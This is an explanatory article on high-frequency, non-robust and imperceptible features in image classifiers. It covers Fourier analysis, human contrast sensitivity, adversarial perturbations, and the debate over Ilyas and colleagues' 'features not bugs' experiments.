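# High-frequency and imperceptible predictive features in image models

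## Spatial frequency, small perturbations and what people can see

An image classifier is a computer program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights until its labels agree with the ones people gave to a large set of example pictures. This does not limit networks to the cues people use, and they also learn others, such as fine detail at very low contrast or patterns that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained networks on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes, after removing everything except fine detail. The remaining detail was nearly invisible to people, but the networks could still label about half of the test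 pictures correctly.

Researchers disagree about what such patterns are, and the disagreement is hard to follow without separating three properties, none of which implies either of the others. A pattern is high-frequency if its brightness varies quickly across the image. It is non-robust if a small change to the pixels can destroy or reverse its relation to the label. It is imperceptible if people do not notice it under stated viewing conditions.

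### Images as sums of waves

The basic unit for describing detail is the grating, a pattern of parallel bars whose brightness varies as a sine wave. National Academies Press' *Basic Concepts in Fourier Analysis* explains that any two-dimensional image equals a sum of gratings. Each grating has a spatial frequency (how many light-dark cycles fit across the image), an orientation, an amplitude (how much the brightness varies) and a phase (where the bars lie). The Fourier transform takes an image and returns the amplitude and phase of every grating in it. Running the calculation backwards restores the image exactly.

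Low frequencies carry the broad areas of light and shade in an image, while high frequencies carry small details, such as a cat's whiskers in the example from *Advanced Image Representation*, an online textbook chapter. An image often stays recognizable if it loses its amplitudes but keeps its phases, whereas scrambling the phases turns it into a jumble. The amplitude at a given frequency is therefore a poor guide to how much that frequency reveals about the object.

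The number of pixels limits the spatial frequencies an image can contain. One cycle needs at least one light and one dark pixel, so an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size for ImageNet networks, holds at most 112 cycles from side to side. Along the diagonal the limit is 112 × √2, or about 158. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested frequencies up to this limit in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*.

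Once an image is written as a sum of gratings, it can be split by frequency. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) do this with a cut-off radius r. The grating z(u, v) makes u cycles across the image and v cycles down it, so its frequency is √(u² + v²). The low-pass filtered image keeps every grating whose frequency is at most r and sets the others to zero. The high-pass filtered image keeps only those others, so the two images add up to the original.

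A cut-off means little without the size of the image. Wang and colleagues set r = 12 for examples from CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide and can hold at most 16 cycles from side to side. In a 224-pixel photograph, the same r would count about nine tenths of the scale as "high". Yin and colleagues use a square region instead of a circle and measure their high-pass band inward from the highest frequency, so their bandwidths are a different quantity from r. Blurring an image, or shrinking it and enlarging it again, is also low-pass filtering. Wolff and colleagues got similar effects from a blur and from a reduction to 64 × 64 pixels, which can hold at most 32 cycles.

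In natural scenes, amplitude falls roughly in inverse proportion to spatial frequency. *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* describes this pattern as nearly universal. Power is the square of amplitude, so it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square of frequency. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) reports an exponent of −2.0 ± 0.1 at the lower frequencies, from fifteen patches of one photograph. *A toolbox for calculating quantitative image properties in aesthetics research* connects the rule with scale invariance, which means that natural scenes have similar structure whether one zooms in or out.

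By this rule, a grating with 100 cycles per image has a fiftieth of the amplitude of one with 2 cycles, and 1/2,500 of its power. Each fine grating is faint, but there are far more fine gratings than coarse ones, so together they can still make up visible texture. An image that keeps only the finest gratings looks almost uniformly grey, and Yin and colleagues had to stretch the contrast of theirs before readers could make anything out. Artificial content is different. Text, for example, often has high contrast at high frequencies, as Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) point out in *Resolution limit of the eye*.

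### Contrast and viewing distance

Whether someone sees a grating depends on its contrast. A common measure is Michelson contrast: (Imax − Imin) / (Imax + Imin), where Imax and Imin are the intensities at the brightest and darkest points (NYU, *Spatial Frequency Channels*). It runs from 0 for plain grey to 1 for full black and white. A person's threshold is the lowest contrast at which they can detect a grating, and their contrast sensitivity is the inverse of that threshold. Someone with a threshold of 0.01 has a sensitivity of 100. The contrast sensitivity function plots sensitivity against spatial frequency and marks the border between gratings a person can see and gratings they can't.

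Otto Schade measured such a curve in the 1950s by an informal procedure that the textbook chapter *Pattern Sensitivity* reproduces. He faded in a grating at a fixed rate, noted the contrast when the observer signalled that lines had appeared, and averaged ten to fifteen readings. Sensitivity dropped steeply at high frequencies, partly because the lens of the eye blurs fine patterns and partly because cells in the retina respond weakly to them. It also dropped a little at the lowest frequencies because of the nervous system, since the optics of the eye pass coarse patterns well. The average adult's sensitivity peaks near 4 cycles per degree of visual angle, and individual peaks range from 2 to 6, according to *Beauty and the beholder*.

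Textbooks often illustrate the contrast sensitivity curve with the Campbell-Robson chart, a single grating that changes in fineness from left to right and in contrast from bottom to top. The edge of the visible region is supposed to trace the viewer's own curve. Tardif, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart Is Not the Contrast Sensitivity*, asked 170 people to fit a curve to that edge and also measured their contrast thresholds. The two did not agree, so the chart can't replace measuring thresholds.

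A degree of visual angle is about the width of a one-centimetre object at a distance of 57 centimetres. Eyes are limited in cycles per degree, whereas image filters work in cycles per image, and converting one to the other takes a single division:

cycles per degree = cycles per image ÷ width of the image in degrees

The finest detail in a 224-pixel image is 112 cycles across its width. That is about 37 cycles per degree if the image spans 3 degrees of the viewer's visual field, and about 9 if it spans 12. Images are 3 degrees wide in model-vs-human, a benchmark that compares the answers of networks with those of people.

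Ashraf and colleagues measured the finest detail people can see. They mounted a monitor on rails and moved it towards and away from 18 observers, which let them vary the fineness of a pattern without resampling it. The average limit was 94 pixels per degree, or 47 cycles per degree, and some individuals reached 120 pixels per degree. Their gratings had almost full contrast, 0.96. Even high-contrast stripes are therefore near the limit at 37 cycles per degree, and the faint detail of a natural photograph would disappear at frequencies well below it. Detail at 9 cycles per degree is not far above the frequency at which people are most sensitive, and it is easy to see at moderate contrast.

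Both situations can arise on one device. By Ashraf and colleagues' figures, a recent iPad Pro has about 65 pixels per degree at a viewing distance of 35 centimetres, so a 224-pixel image at its native size is about 3.4 degrees wide. Zooming in 3.5 times widens it to about 12 degrees. Stepping back makes it span a smaller angle, which amounts to sampling it more coarsely (Brown University lecture slides, 2017). Hybrid images use this effect by combining the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another, so viewers see one picture from near and a different one from far.

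*How the window of visibility varies around polar angle* lists luminance, duration and position in the visual field among the conditions that affect visibility, besides size and distance. In Ashraf and colleagues' experiment, the resolution limit for black-and-white patterns was lower by a factor of 2.3 at ten degrees from the centre of gaze. Brief displays shift sensitivity towards coarser patterns, and Wolff and colleagues calculate that at the 200 milliseconds used in model-vs-human, the eye behaves much like a low-pass filter. Wang and colleagues base part of their argument on the assumption that people perceive only the low-frequency part of an image. When the cut-off is given in cycles per image without a viewing distance, whether that assumption holds can depend on the screen.

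### Small changes that change the answer

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a model answer wrongly. Researchers set a limit, epsilon (ε), on the size of the change. A common measure of size is the largest change to any single pixel value. With pixel values between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues use ε = 8/255, about 3 percent of the range. Another measure is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

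Neither spatial frequency nor perturbation size measures visibility. A grating that varies by 8/255 above and below mid-grey has a Michelson contrast of about 6 percent on a display whose light output is proportional to pixel value. People can detect contrasts below 1 percent at the spatial frequencies they see best. The same limit on perturbation size, ε, therefore permits some changes a viewer would spot at once and others nobody could see.

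The standard search method is projected gradient descent. It starts from the image itself, or from a random point within ε of it, and computes the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The method moves every pixel a short step in that direction, trims any change from the original image larger than ε back to ε (the "projection"), and repeats. In symbols, x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇L)), where α is the step size, ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and Π the projection. Because the search can miss a perturbation that would fool the model, accuracy under this attack is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, which Wang and colleagues define as average accuracy on the worst image within ε of each test image.

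Researchers use the same limit, ε, to classify the features a network may have learned. In this literature, a feature is any function from an image to a number, and it is useful if that number correlates with the label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation holds under every perturbation within ε, and non-robust otherwise. Ilyas and colleagues made this distinction central in 2019. Fewer features count as robust when ε is larger.

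At each step, adversarial training computes perturbations that attack the current network, keeps the correct labels, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The resulting network depends less on patterns that perturbations within the ε limit can reverse. It usually loses some accuracy on ordinary images, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

Much of the later argument depends on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation computed for one model to mislead another too. If two networks have learned the same non-robust feature from their data, a perturbation that reverses the feature should fool both. There is no obvious reason for a perturbation to transfer if it exploits an accident of one network's weights.

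### Shortcuts, texture and shape

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails under the conditions the designers care about. Geirhos and colleagues used the word in roughly this sense in 2020. Yin and colleagues recall a simple example in which experimenters made a "cheating" version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the position of one pixel encoded the digit. A network trained on this version can do well in-distribution, on test images made the same way with the pixel, without learning the shapes of the digits. It does badly out-of-distribution, on images without the pixel.

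A single point contains all frequencies, as National Academies Press notes, so that pixel is not specifically high-frequency. If it is bright enough, a person can see it and no small perturbation can hide it. A feature is called a shortcut because of what happens when conditions change, and it can be fine or coarse, visible or invisible.

Texture and shape are another pair of cues that can suggest different answers. Researchers create such conflicts with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, for instance giving a bear's outline a keyboard's surface. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue. On the 1,200 style-transfer images in model-vs-human, people score 0.96, and Wolff and colleagues report 0.60 for OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large network trained on images and captions. The score excludes answers that match neither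 cue, so a network can have a high shape bias and still be wrong most of the time. Texture also isn't always high-frequency, since a zebra's stripes are texture and can be quite broad.

### Telling the three properties apart

The patterns in this example are invented. Each occurs in only one class of 224-pixel images, which makes it a useful feature, and ε is 8/255.

A high-frequency feature can be both visible and robust to small perturbations. In an image 224 pixels wide, black and white vertical stripes one pixel wide have a frequency of 112 cycles per image, the highest possible for vertical stripes. They are easy to see when the image spans 12 degrees of the viewer's visual field, and changing each pixel by 8/255 barely reduces their contrast.

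If we move the screen away until the image is 1 degree wide, the stripes reach 112 cycles per degree, more than twice the average limit of sight, and the viewer sees plain grey. The network still receives the same pixels, so the feature is as robust as before even though it is now imperceptible.

A soft grating of 24 cycles per image that varies by 4/255 above and below mid-grey is non-robust, but it is neither high-frequency nor imperceptible. When the image spans 12 degrees of visual angle, the grating has 2 cycles per degree and a contrast of about 3 percent, which a person can see against a plain background. A perturbation of 8/255 is enough to invert it, putting light bars where the dark ones were.

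Real adversarial perturbations also need not be high-frequency. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against an ordinarily trained network lean towards high frequencies, while those against an adversarially trained network concentrate more in low frequencies.

There are three competing views of the patterns people can't see. The first is that they are real signal that people don't use, and are as predictive on new images as on old ones. The second is that they are shortcuts, meaning superficial regularities in a dataset that stop being predictive when the camera, processing or source of the images changes. The third is that many adversarial perturbations exploit faults in the particular network, and so don't correspond to any predictive pattern in the images.

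## The view that hidden features are real signal

Before 2019, most explanations of adversarial perturbations treated them as aberrations caused by flukes in a finite training set or by the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) started from the training objective instead. Training lowers a loss that depends only on how well a network's outputs match the labels. If the cats in the training pictures tend to have visible tails, responding to tails lowers the loss. If the same pictures also share a faint pattern of pixel values that nobody has noticed, responding to that pattern lowers the loss too. People think of a tail as part of what a cat is, but the loss does not encode this, so it does not favor tails over any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

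On this view, a network that changes its answer after a tiny perturbation may have learned nothing false about the data. The perturbation reversed a pattern that does predict the label, and the network's answer changed with it. If so, these patterns should be enough to classify new, unaltered pictures without visible features such as tails. Ordinary training on data that lacks these patterns should also produce a network that is more robust to tiny perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues built four data sets to test these predictions.

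### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, with a label y that is either +1 or −1. The value of a feature f for an image x is f(x), rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. E stands for the average over all images and labels. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ greater than zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ greater than zero, if

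E[ inf over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here Δ is the set of allowed perturbations, and "inf" is the lowest value that any of them can produce. The attack can use a different perturbation for each image. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. Small perturbations can make such a feature negatively correlated with the label.

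In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant b and takes the sign: C(x) = sgn(b + Σ w · f(x)). In a deep network, the features are the outputs of the second-to-last layer, and the last layer applies the weights. Ordinary training favors useful features regardless of how robust they are, whereas adversarial training penalizes reliance on non-robust features.

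Neither formula includes spatial frequency or human perception. Ilyas and colleagues call the patterns imperceptible, but their experiments control robustness rather than perceptibility.

### An example with 10,000 weak pixels

These definitions grew out of a simpler model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which shows how a very predictive feature can be fragile. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and the value of each is 0.02 times the label plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single pixel matches the label only 50.8 percent of the time. Averaging all the pixels leaves the signal at 0.02 times the label but divides the noise's standard deviation by √10,000 = 100, to 0.01. The signal is now twice the standard deviation of the noise, so the sign of the average matches the label about 97.7 percent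 of the time.

Shifting every pixel by 0.04 against the label changes the signal from 0.02 to −0.02 times the label and leaves the noise unchanged, so accuracy drops to about 2.3 percent. The shift is only a twenty-fifth of the noise in any one pixel. By the definitions, the rescaled average has a usefulness of 0.89 on unaltered images and −0.89 under attack.

Tsipras and colleagues add one strong feature, equal to the label with probability p and to its opposite otherwise. With p = 0.95, its usefulness is 0.90, and a shift of 0.04 only lowers that to 0.86. A classifier that reads this feature alone is 95 percent accurate with or without the attack. Doing much better on ordinary data requires using the weak pixels. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if an attack can shift each weak pixel by at least twice its mean, any classifier with an error rate of at most e on ordinary data has an accuracy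 of at most e · p/(1 − p) under attack. For p = 0.95 the multiplier is 19, so a classifier that is 99 percent accurate on ordinary data is at most 19 percent accurate under attack. More training data would not remove this limit, because it comes from the data distribution itself.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on how fine the pattern is. In the example, all the pixels brighten or darken together, so the pattern is a change in overall brightness, which is the lowest possible frequency. If we reverse the sign in every second column, the pattern becomes the finest possible vertical stripes, and the percentages stay the same.

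Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features in real pictures, using linear features that separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. A linear feature multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If the limit ε applies to the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, its robustness has a simple formula:

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε · ‖a‖ / s

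Here a is the vector of pixel weights, ‖a‖ is its length, and s is the standard deviation of the weighted sum across the data. A pattern that varies little from picture to picture has a small s, so a small perturbation can overwhelm it. In Goh's plot, the high-frequency features were less robust and less useful than the low-frequency ones, and no single feature was both useful and non-robust. Goh added up all the non-robust features, giving each the sign that matched its slight correlation with the label. The sum was useful and non-robust, like the averaged pixels in the model.

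Tsipras and colleagues saw similar behaviour on the MNIST handwritten digits. An ordinary linear classifier gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. Some of those weak correlations may be accidents of a finite sample rather than real signal. Li and Li (2024) proved a related result for a small neural network in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*. Their data contain sparse robust features and dense non-robust ones, and ordinary training mainly learns the dense ones.

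### A training set without the fragile features

Nobody can list the features of a real photograph and delete the fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter instead, on the assumption that it relies mostly on robust features. They built their robust data set as follows:

1. Train a network adversarially on the original pictures.
2. Take a training picture x with label y, and record the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer.
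3. Pick another training picture at random, whatever its class.
4. Adjust the pixels of this second picture by gradient descent until the network's outputs for it are close to those recorded for x. This took 1,000 steps for CIFAR-10.
5. Save the adjusted picture with the label y.

The recipe starts from a random picture to break unwanted correlations. Features the network does not use should stay as they were in that picture, which has no connection with y. The recipe relies on the adjustment leaving these features alone, which Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge they could not enforce.

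The non-robust data set is made the same way, but with an ordinarily trained network as the filter. Its pictures look more like the random starting pictures than like x, so most of the labels seem wrong to a person. Ilyas and colleagues then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on original CIFAR-10 pictures, which belong to ten classes of animals and vehicles. The last two columns give accuracy under attack, where ε is the maximum allowed square root of the sum of squared pixel changes.

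| Training | Unaltered test pictures | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training pictures raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5 to 48.2 percent. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends on the data as well as on the training method. Accuracy under a given attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but they also tested the network trained on the robust set with up to 2,500 steps of projected gradient descent and with a second kind of attack. No setting lowered its accuracy by more than two percentage points.

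Training on the robust set produces a much less robust network than adversarial training does, partly because the set's pictures differ from ordinary ones. Under attack at ε = 0.25, the network trained on the set kept 62.5 percent accuracy on new pictures made the same way, compared with 48.3 percent on ordinary test pictures.

The 87.7 percent for the non-robust set is striking, but the recipe doesn't limit how far the pixels may move from the starting picture, so some of the information about x could be in changes that are neither small nor fragile. The recipes for the other two data sets avoid this problem by limiting the size of the change.

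### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

For these sets, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the original pictures. They then chose a target class for each picture and ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent to make the network assign the picture to that class. The total change could not exceed ε = 0.5 for CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so a change of that size, if spread evenly, alters each value by about 0.009, or a little over 2/255. They saved the perturbed picture with the target class as its label.

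In the random-target set, the target is any class with equal probability. In the fixed-target set, it is always the class after the true one, so cats are labeled "deer" and dogs "frog". The pictures look almost identical to the originals, so the labels look wrong to a person. Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on unaltered ones with their true labels.

On CIFAR-10, the networks got 63.3 percent right after training on the random-target set and 43.7 percent after training on the fixed-target set. Guessing would get 10 percent. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine broader ones, the figures were 87.9 and 64.4 percent.

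The Restricted ImageNet percentages need careful interpretation because 118 of the dataset's 203 original classes are dog breeds. If the test pictures keep those proportions, answering "dog" every time would score 58 percent. But the fixed-target network can't have reached its score by repeating the most common label in its training set. Under the fixed rule, dog pictures have another class's label, so repeating that label would almost always be wrong.

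The fixed-target set is the harder test because its visible content is misleading. During training, a network sees thousands of cat pictures that have been changed faintly towards "deer" and labelled "deer". It can fit them by learning that cat shapes mean "deer", or by learning that the faint pattern does. On ordinary test pictures, a network that learned the shapes will label real cats as deer, while one that learned the faint pattern will recognise real deer to the extent that they contain that pattern. In the random-target set, cat shapes appear about equally often with every label, so they neither help nor mislead the network.

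Ilyas and colleagues measured both solutions by scoring the fixed-target network a second time, against shifted labels that count "deer" as the right answer for a cat. Its predictions matched the shifted labels on only 16.2 percent of the test pictures and the true labels on 43.7 percent. The researchers also repeated the construction using perturbations computed against an adversarially trained network, which should have few non-robust features to exploit. With these perturbations, predictions matched the true labels on 5.8 percent of the pictures and the shifted labels on 65.5 percent.

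If the hidden features are real signal, they should also work on pictures from outside the original collection. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers gathered later and whose pictures differ slightly from CIFAR-10's. The random-target network got 55 percent right and the fixed-target network 44 percent, both higher than expected from the usual relation between scores on the two test sets. But CIFAR-10.1 closely imitates the original collection, so this is only a mild test of whether the features still work when the camera or source changes.

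The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the work, with replies, in August 2019. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commentators, both sceptical at first, independently rebuilt the wrong-label experiments. One of them, Nakkiran, reports in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) that larger perturbations gave weaker results. When the limit was 8/255 per pixel value, the fixed-target network agreed with the true labels on 23.7 percent of test pictures and with the shifted labels on 40.4 percent. The network still learned something from the hidden pattern, but visible shapes had more influence. How much a network relies on each therefore depends on the details of the attack.

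### Do visible features leak into the perturbations?

In the control experiment, networks trained on images perturbed towards random target classes using the adversarially trained network still got 25.2 percent right, well above chance, although those perturbations should contain hardly any non-robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, proposed that a small perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature but can shift it slightly towards the target class, and that a network might learn from this shift. This explanation also casts doubt on the 63.3 percent result.

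Replying to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain the mechanism with a single feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that a perturbation can change by 0.1. After random relabelling, the feature averages zero for both labels. The perturbations then raise the average to 0.1 for pictures labelled "cat" and lower it to −0.1 for pictures labelled "dog". A network can learn this small difference and use it to classify ordinary pictures correctly, since the feature is at full strength in them. This fails with fixed targets, where a real cat is labelled "dog". The perturbation only lowers the cat's feature from 1 to 0.9, so positive values go with the label "dog", which is wrong for ordinary pictures.

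Goh measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with ten linear features whose robustness can be checked exactly. A linear classifier trained on the random-target set with only these features got 23.5 percent of the ordinary test pictures right. Goh describes this as at least 23.5 of 88 points, but the 88 matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 result is 63.3 percent, which makes the share larger, at more than a third. The 23.5 percent figure is also a weak lower bound, because a deep network could extract more from robust features than a linear classifier can. On the fixed-target set, the same method scored 6.81 percent, which is below chance, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy there.

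Engstrom and colleagues accept the point about random targets but reply that they designed the fixed-target set partly to rule out leakage. That makes 43.7 percent the more trustworthy figure for the accuracy non-robust features alone can achieve on CIFAR-10. It may be an underestimate, since the network learned them from images whose visible features indicated a different class.

Goh's other comment exposed a gap in the definitions. Combining a robust, useful feature with a fragile one that predicts nothing can produce a feature that is formally both useful and non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues agree that their definition allows this, but argue that such mixtures do not explain the fixed-target result. An attack on such a mixture would reverse only the fragile part. A network trained on the resulting pictures would link the predictive part to the wrong label and fail on ordinary test pictures,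 whereas their networks did much better than chance. Both sides acknowledged that they still lacked a definition that excludes such mixtures.

### Is the new network copying the old one?

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) gives a different explanation based on distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another. The wrong labels are the answers a trained network gives to those pictures, so they contain information about that network, and a new network trained on them may recover part of what the first had learned.

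Wallace showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled pictures even without perturbations. Wallace first trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, reaching a test accuracy of 63.1 percent, then used it to label all 50,000 training pictures and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures and their wrong labels classified 49.7 percent of the ordinary test set correctly. In a second experiment, Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on the clothes and those labels classified 91 percent of real digits correctly.

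Engstrom and colleagues reply that this agrees with their own account if the new network learns features from the old one. It cannot be copying the old network's weights, because the experiments also work when the two networks have different architectures. Suppose a mediocre network has learned that green backgrounds go with frogs, and so labels a horse on grass "frog". A network trained on that mistake can learn the link between green and frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs. If the old network's mistakes came from patterns that do not generalize, the new network would learn those patterns and do badly on the test set.

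Proponents of this view also point to perturbed pictures that Nakkiran built to fool one network without misleading others. These pictures also have the labels that the fooled network gives them, but a new network trained on them learns almost nothing about the true classes. Labels that agree with a trained network are therefore not enough for a new network to learn the true classes.

Wallace's results show that good test accuracy after training on wrong labels is not enough to establish that the new network learned from non-robust features. It may have learned from a feature such as a green background, which is easy to see and which a tiny perturbation cannot remove. In the fixed-target experiment, the case for non-robust features also depends on the small limit on the perturbations and the low agreement with the shifted labels.

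Later theoretical work supports the idea that perturbations contain information about the classes. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* shows that, for networks with one hidden layer and mutually orthogonal training samples, even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough class features for a network to generalize. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* drops the restriction on the data and proves that wide two-layer networks trained on mislabelled adversarial pictures make the same predictions as those trained on clean, correctly labelled ones. Practical image networks have many more layers than the networks in either paper.

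### Why perturbations transfer

The account also predicts which networks a perturbation should fool. If perturbations transfer because two networks rely on the same non-robust features, an architecture that learns those features easily should be more vulnerable to perturbations that exploit them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with perturbations computed for a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network. They trained five architectures on the fixed-target set built from those perturbations and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary test pictures. They also trained the same architectures on the original data and counted how often perturbations for the ResNet-50 fooled them. Architectures that were more accurate after training on the fixed-target set were fooled more often after training on the original data.

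A correlation across five points is weak evidence, and a general similarity to the ResNet-50 could raise both measures. However, Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations add a sixth point at the other extreme. They rarely fool other networks, and other networks learn almost nothing from them. According to Engstrom and colleagues, this puts the sixth point close to the original trend line.

### Vulnerability as a mismatch between two distances

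Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case they could solve exactly. The data come from two bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds of points, one centred at μ and the other at −μ. Both have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far the points spread in each direction. The best classifier labels a point x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions with little spread, because even a small displacement there is informative.

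The size of a perturbation δ can be measured in two ways. The attacker's limit uses ordinary distance, √(δᵀδ). The classifier's output depends on the Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), which measures distance relative to the spread of the data. A perturbation that is small in ordinary distance can still be large in Mahalanobis distance.

In an invented example, a classifier has two independent measurements. The first averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each alone predicts the class correctly 97.7 percent of the time, so the data give no reason to prefer either. The best classifier uses both, giving the second ten times as much weight per unit, and is right 99.8 percent of the time. A perturbation of length 0.2, almost entirely in the second measurement, lowers its accuracy to about 49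 percent. A classifier using only the first measurement would still be right 94.5 percent of the time under an attack of the same length.

Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a fixed total variance, the loss an attack adds is smallest when the data spread equally in every direction, so that the two distances agree up to a constant factor. In their version of the problem, the attacker pays a price C for the size of the perturbation. If σᵢ is the variance in direction i, the added loss is the sum over all directions of

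(1 + 1/(Cσᵢ − 1))² − 1

This holds when C is larger than 1/σᵢ in every direction, and a term grows without limit as its variance shrinks towards 1/C. Natural photographs have low amplitude at high frequencies, so fine gratings are obvious candidates for these low-variance directions. However, the theorem is about variance, so it would apply equally to a coarse pattern that hardly varies from picture to picture.

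Adversarial training has a precise effect in this model. It learns the true centres but replaces the true covariance with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix, which represents equal spread in every direction, and λ generally falls as the allowed perturbation grows. The formula inflates small variances most. In the two-measurement case, setting 1/λ to 0.1 cuts the weight on the second measurement from ten times that on the first to about a third of it. Ilyas and colleagues compare this to imposing a prior, a preference brought in from outside the data, for features that respect the attacker's idea of a small change. Since people chose that idea, they describe adversarial vulnerability as a human phenomenon.

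Results on Gaussian data do not always hold for photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) gives an example in which a classifier reaches perfect accuracy on unaltered test data even after training on data perturbed by an arbitrarily strong attack. Nothing similar happens with CIFAR-10. The two-distance model is best read as explaining how real signal can be fragile. The evidence that photographs contain such signal comes from the wrong-label experiments.

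### What the authors do not claim

The title of the 2019 work led many readers to think it took a stronger position than it did. Engstrom and colleagues, who wrote it, responded with two "non-claims". First, they do not claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They accept that some perturbations, such as Nakkiran's, exploit overfitting or other faults of a network. They claim that perturbations *can* work by reversing features that help on ordinary pictures, and that those found by standard methods do so at least in part. A network with no faults would then still be vulnerable. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on this distinction and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for perturbed pictures that do not directly use non-robust features.

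Engstrom and colleagues also do not claim that adversarial examples come purely from the data set. Some networks may not learn a predictive pattern even when it is present in the pictures, and some patterns may be learnable only by certain architectures. The robust data set supports the narrower conclusion that ordinary training does not produce equally vulnerable networks on all data. They use this result to argue against explanations that blame a single ingredient, such as a particular architecture or weight-update method, because their more robust networks had all the same ingredients.

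*Natural Jammers* (2026) summarizes a 2023 objection that non-robust features are useful only for networks trained on labels. All four data sets came from such networks, so they can't show whether the objection is right. They also don't show how common non-robust features are outside everyday photographs, though *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the distinction between robust and non-robust features to medical images.

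## The view that hidden features are superficial shortcuts

The wrong-label experiments tested fragile patterns only on pictures from the original collection or a close imitation of it, so they don't show whether the patterns are more than surface regularities of that collection. Two years before Ilyas and colleagues, Jo and Bengio (2017) asked in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* how a network could classify new pictures so well and still fail after a tiny perturbation. They hypothesized that networks tend to learn surface statistics that training and test pictures share, and that adversarial perturbations destroy these cues.

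### Filtering pictures without hiding the objects

To test this, Jo and Bengio filtered two data sets of 32-pixel colour images, aiming to change the surface statistics while keeping the objects recognizable. The data sets were CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house-number digits. One filter was low-pass. Its cut-off radius was 11 for CIFAR-10, which keeps roughly 37 percent of a picture's frequency components, and 4.25 for SVHN, which keeps roughly 6 percent. The other filter deleted each component, coarse or fine, with a probability of 10 percent, using the same random mask for every picture in the data set.

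They then trained networks of 92 and 200 layers on each version of the pictures and tested every network on all the versions. The 200-layer network had these error rates on CIFAR-10:

| Training pictures | Unfiltered test | Low-pass test | Randomly filtered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-pass | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
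| All three together | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

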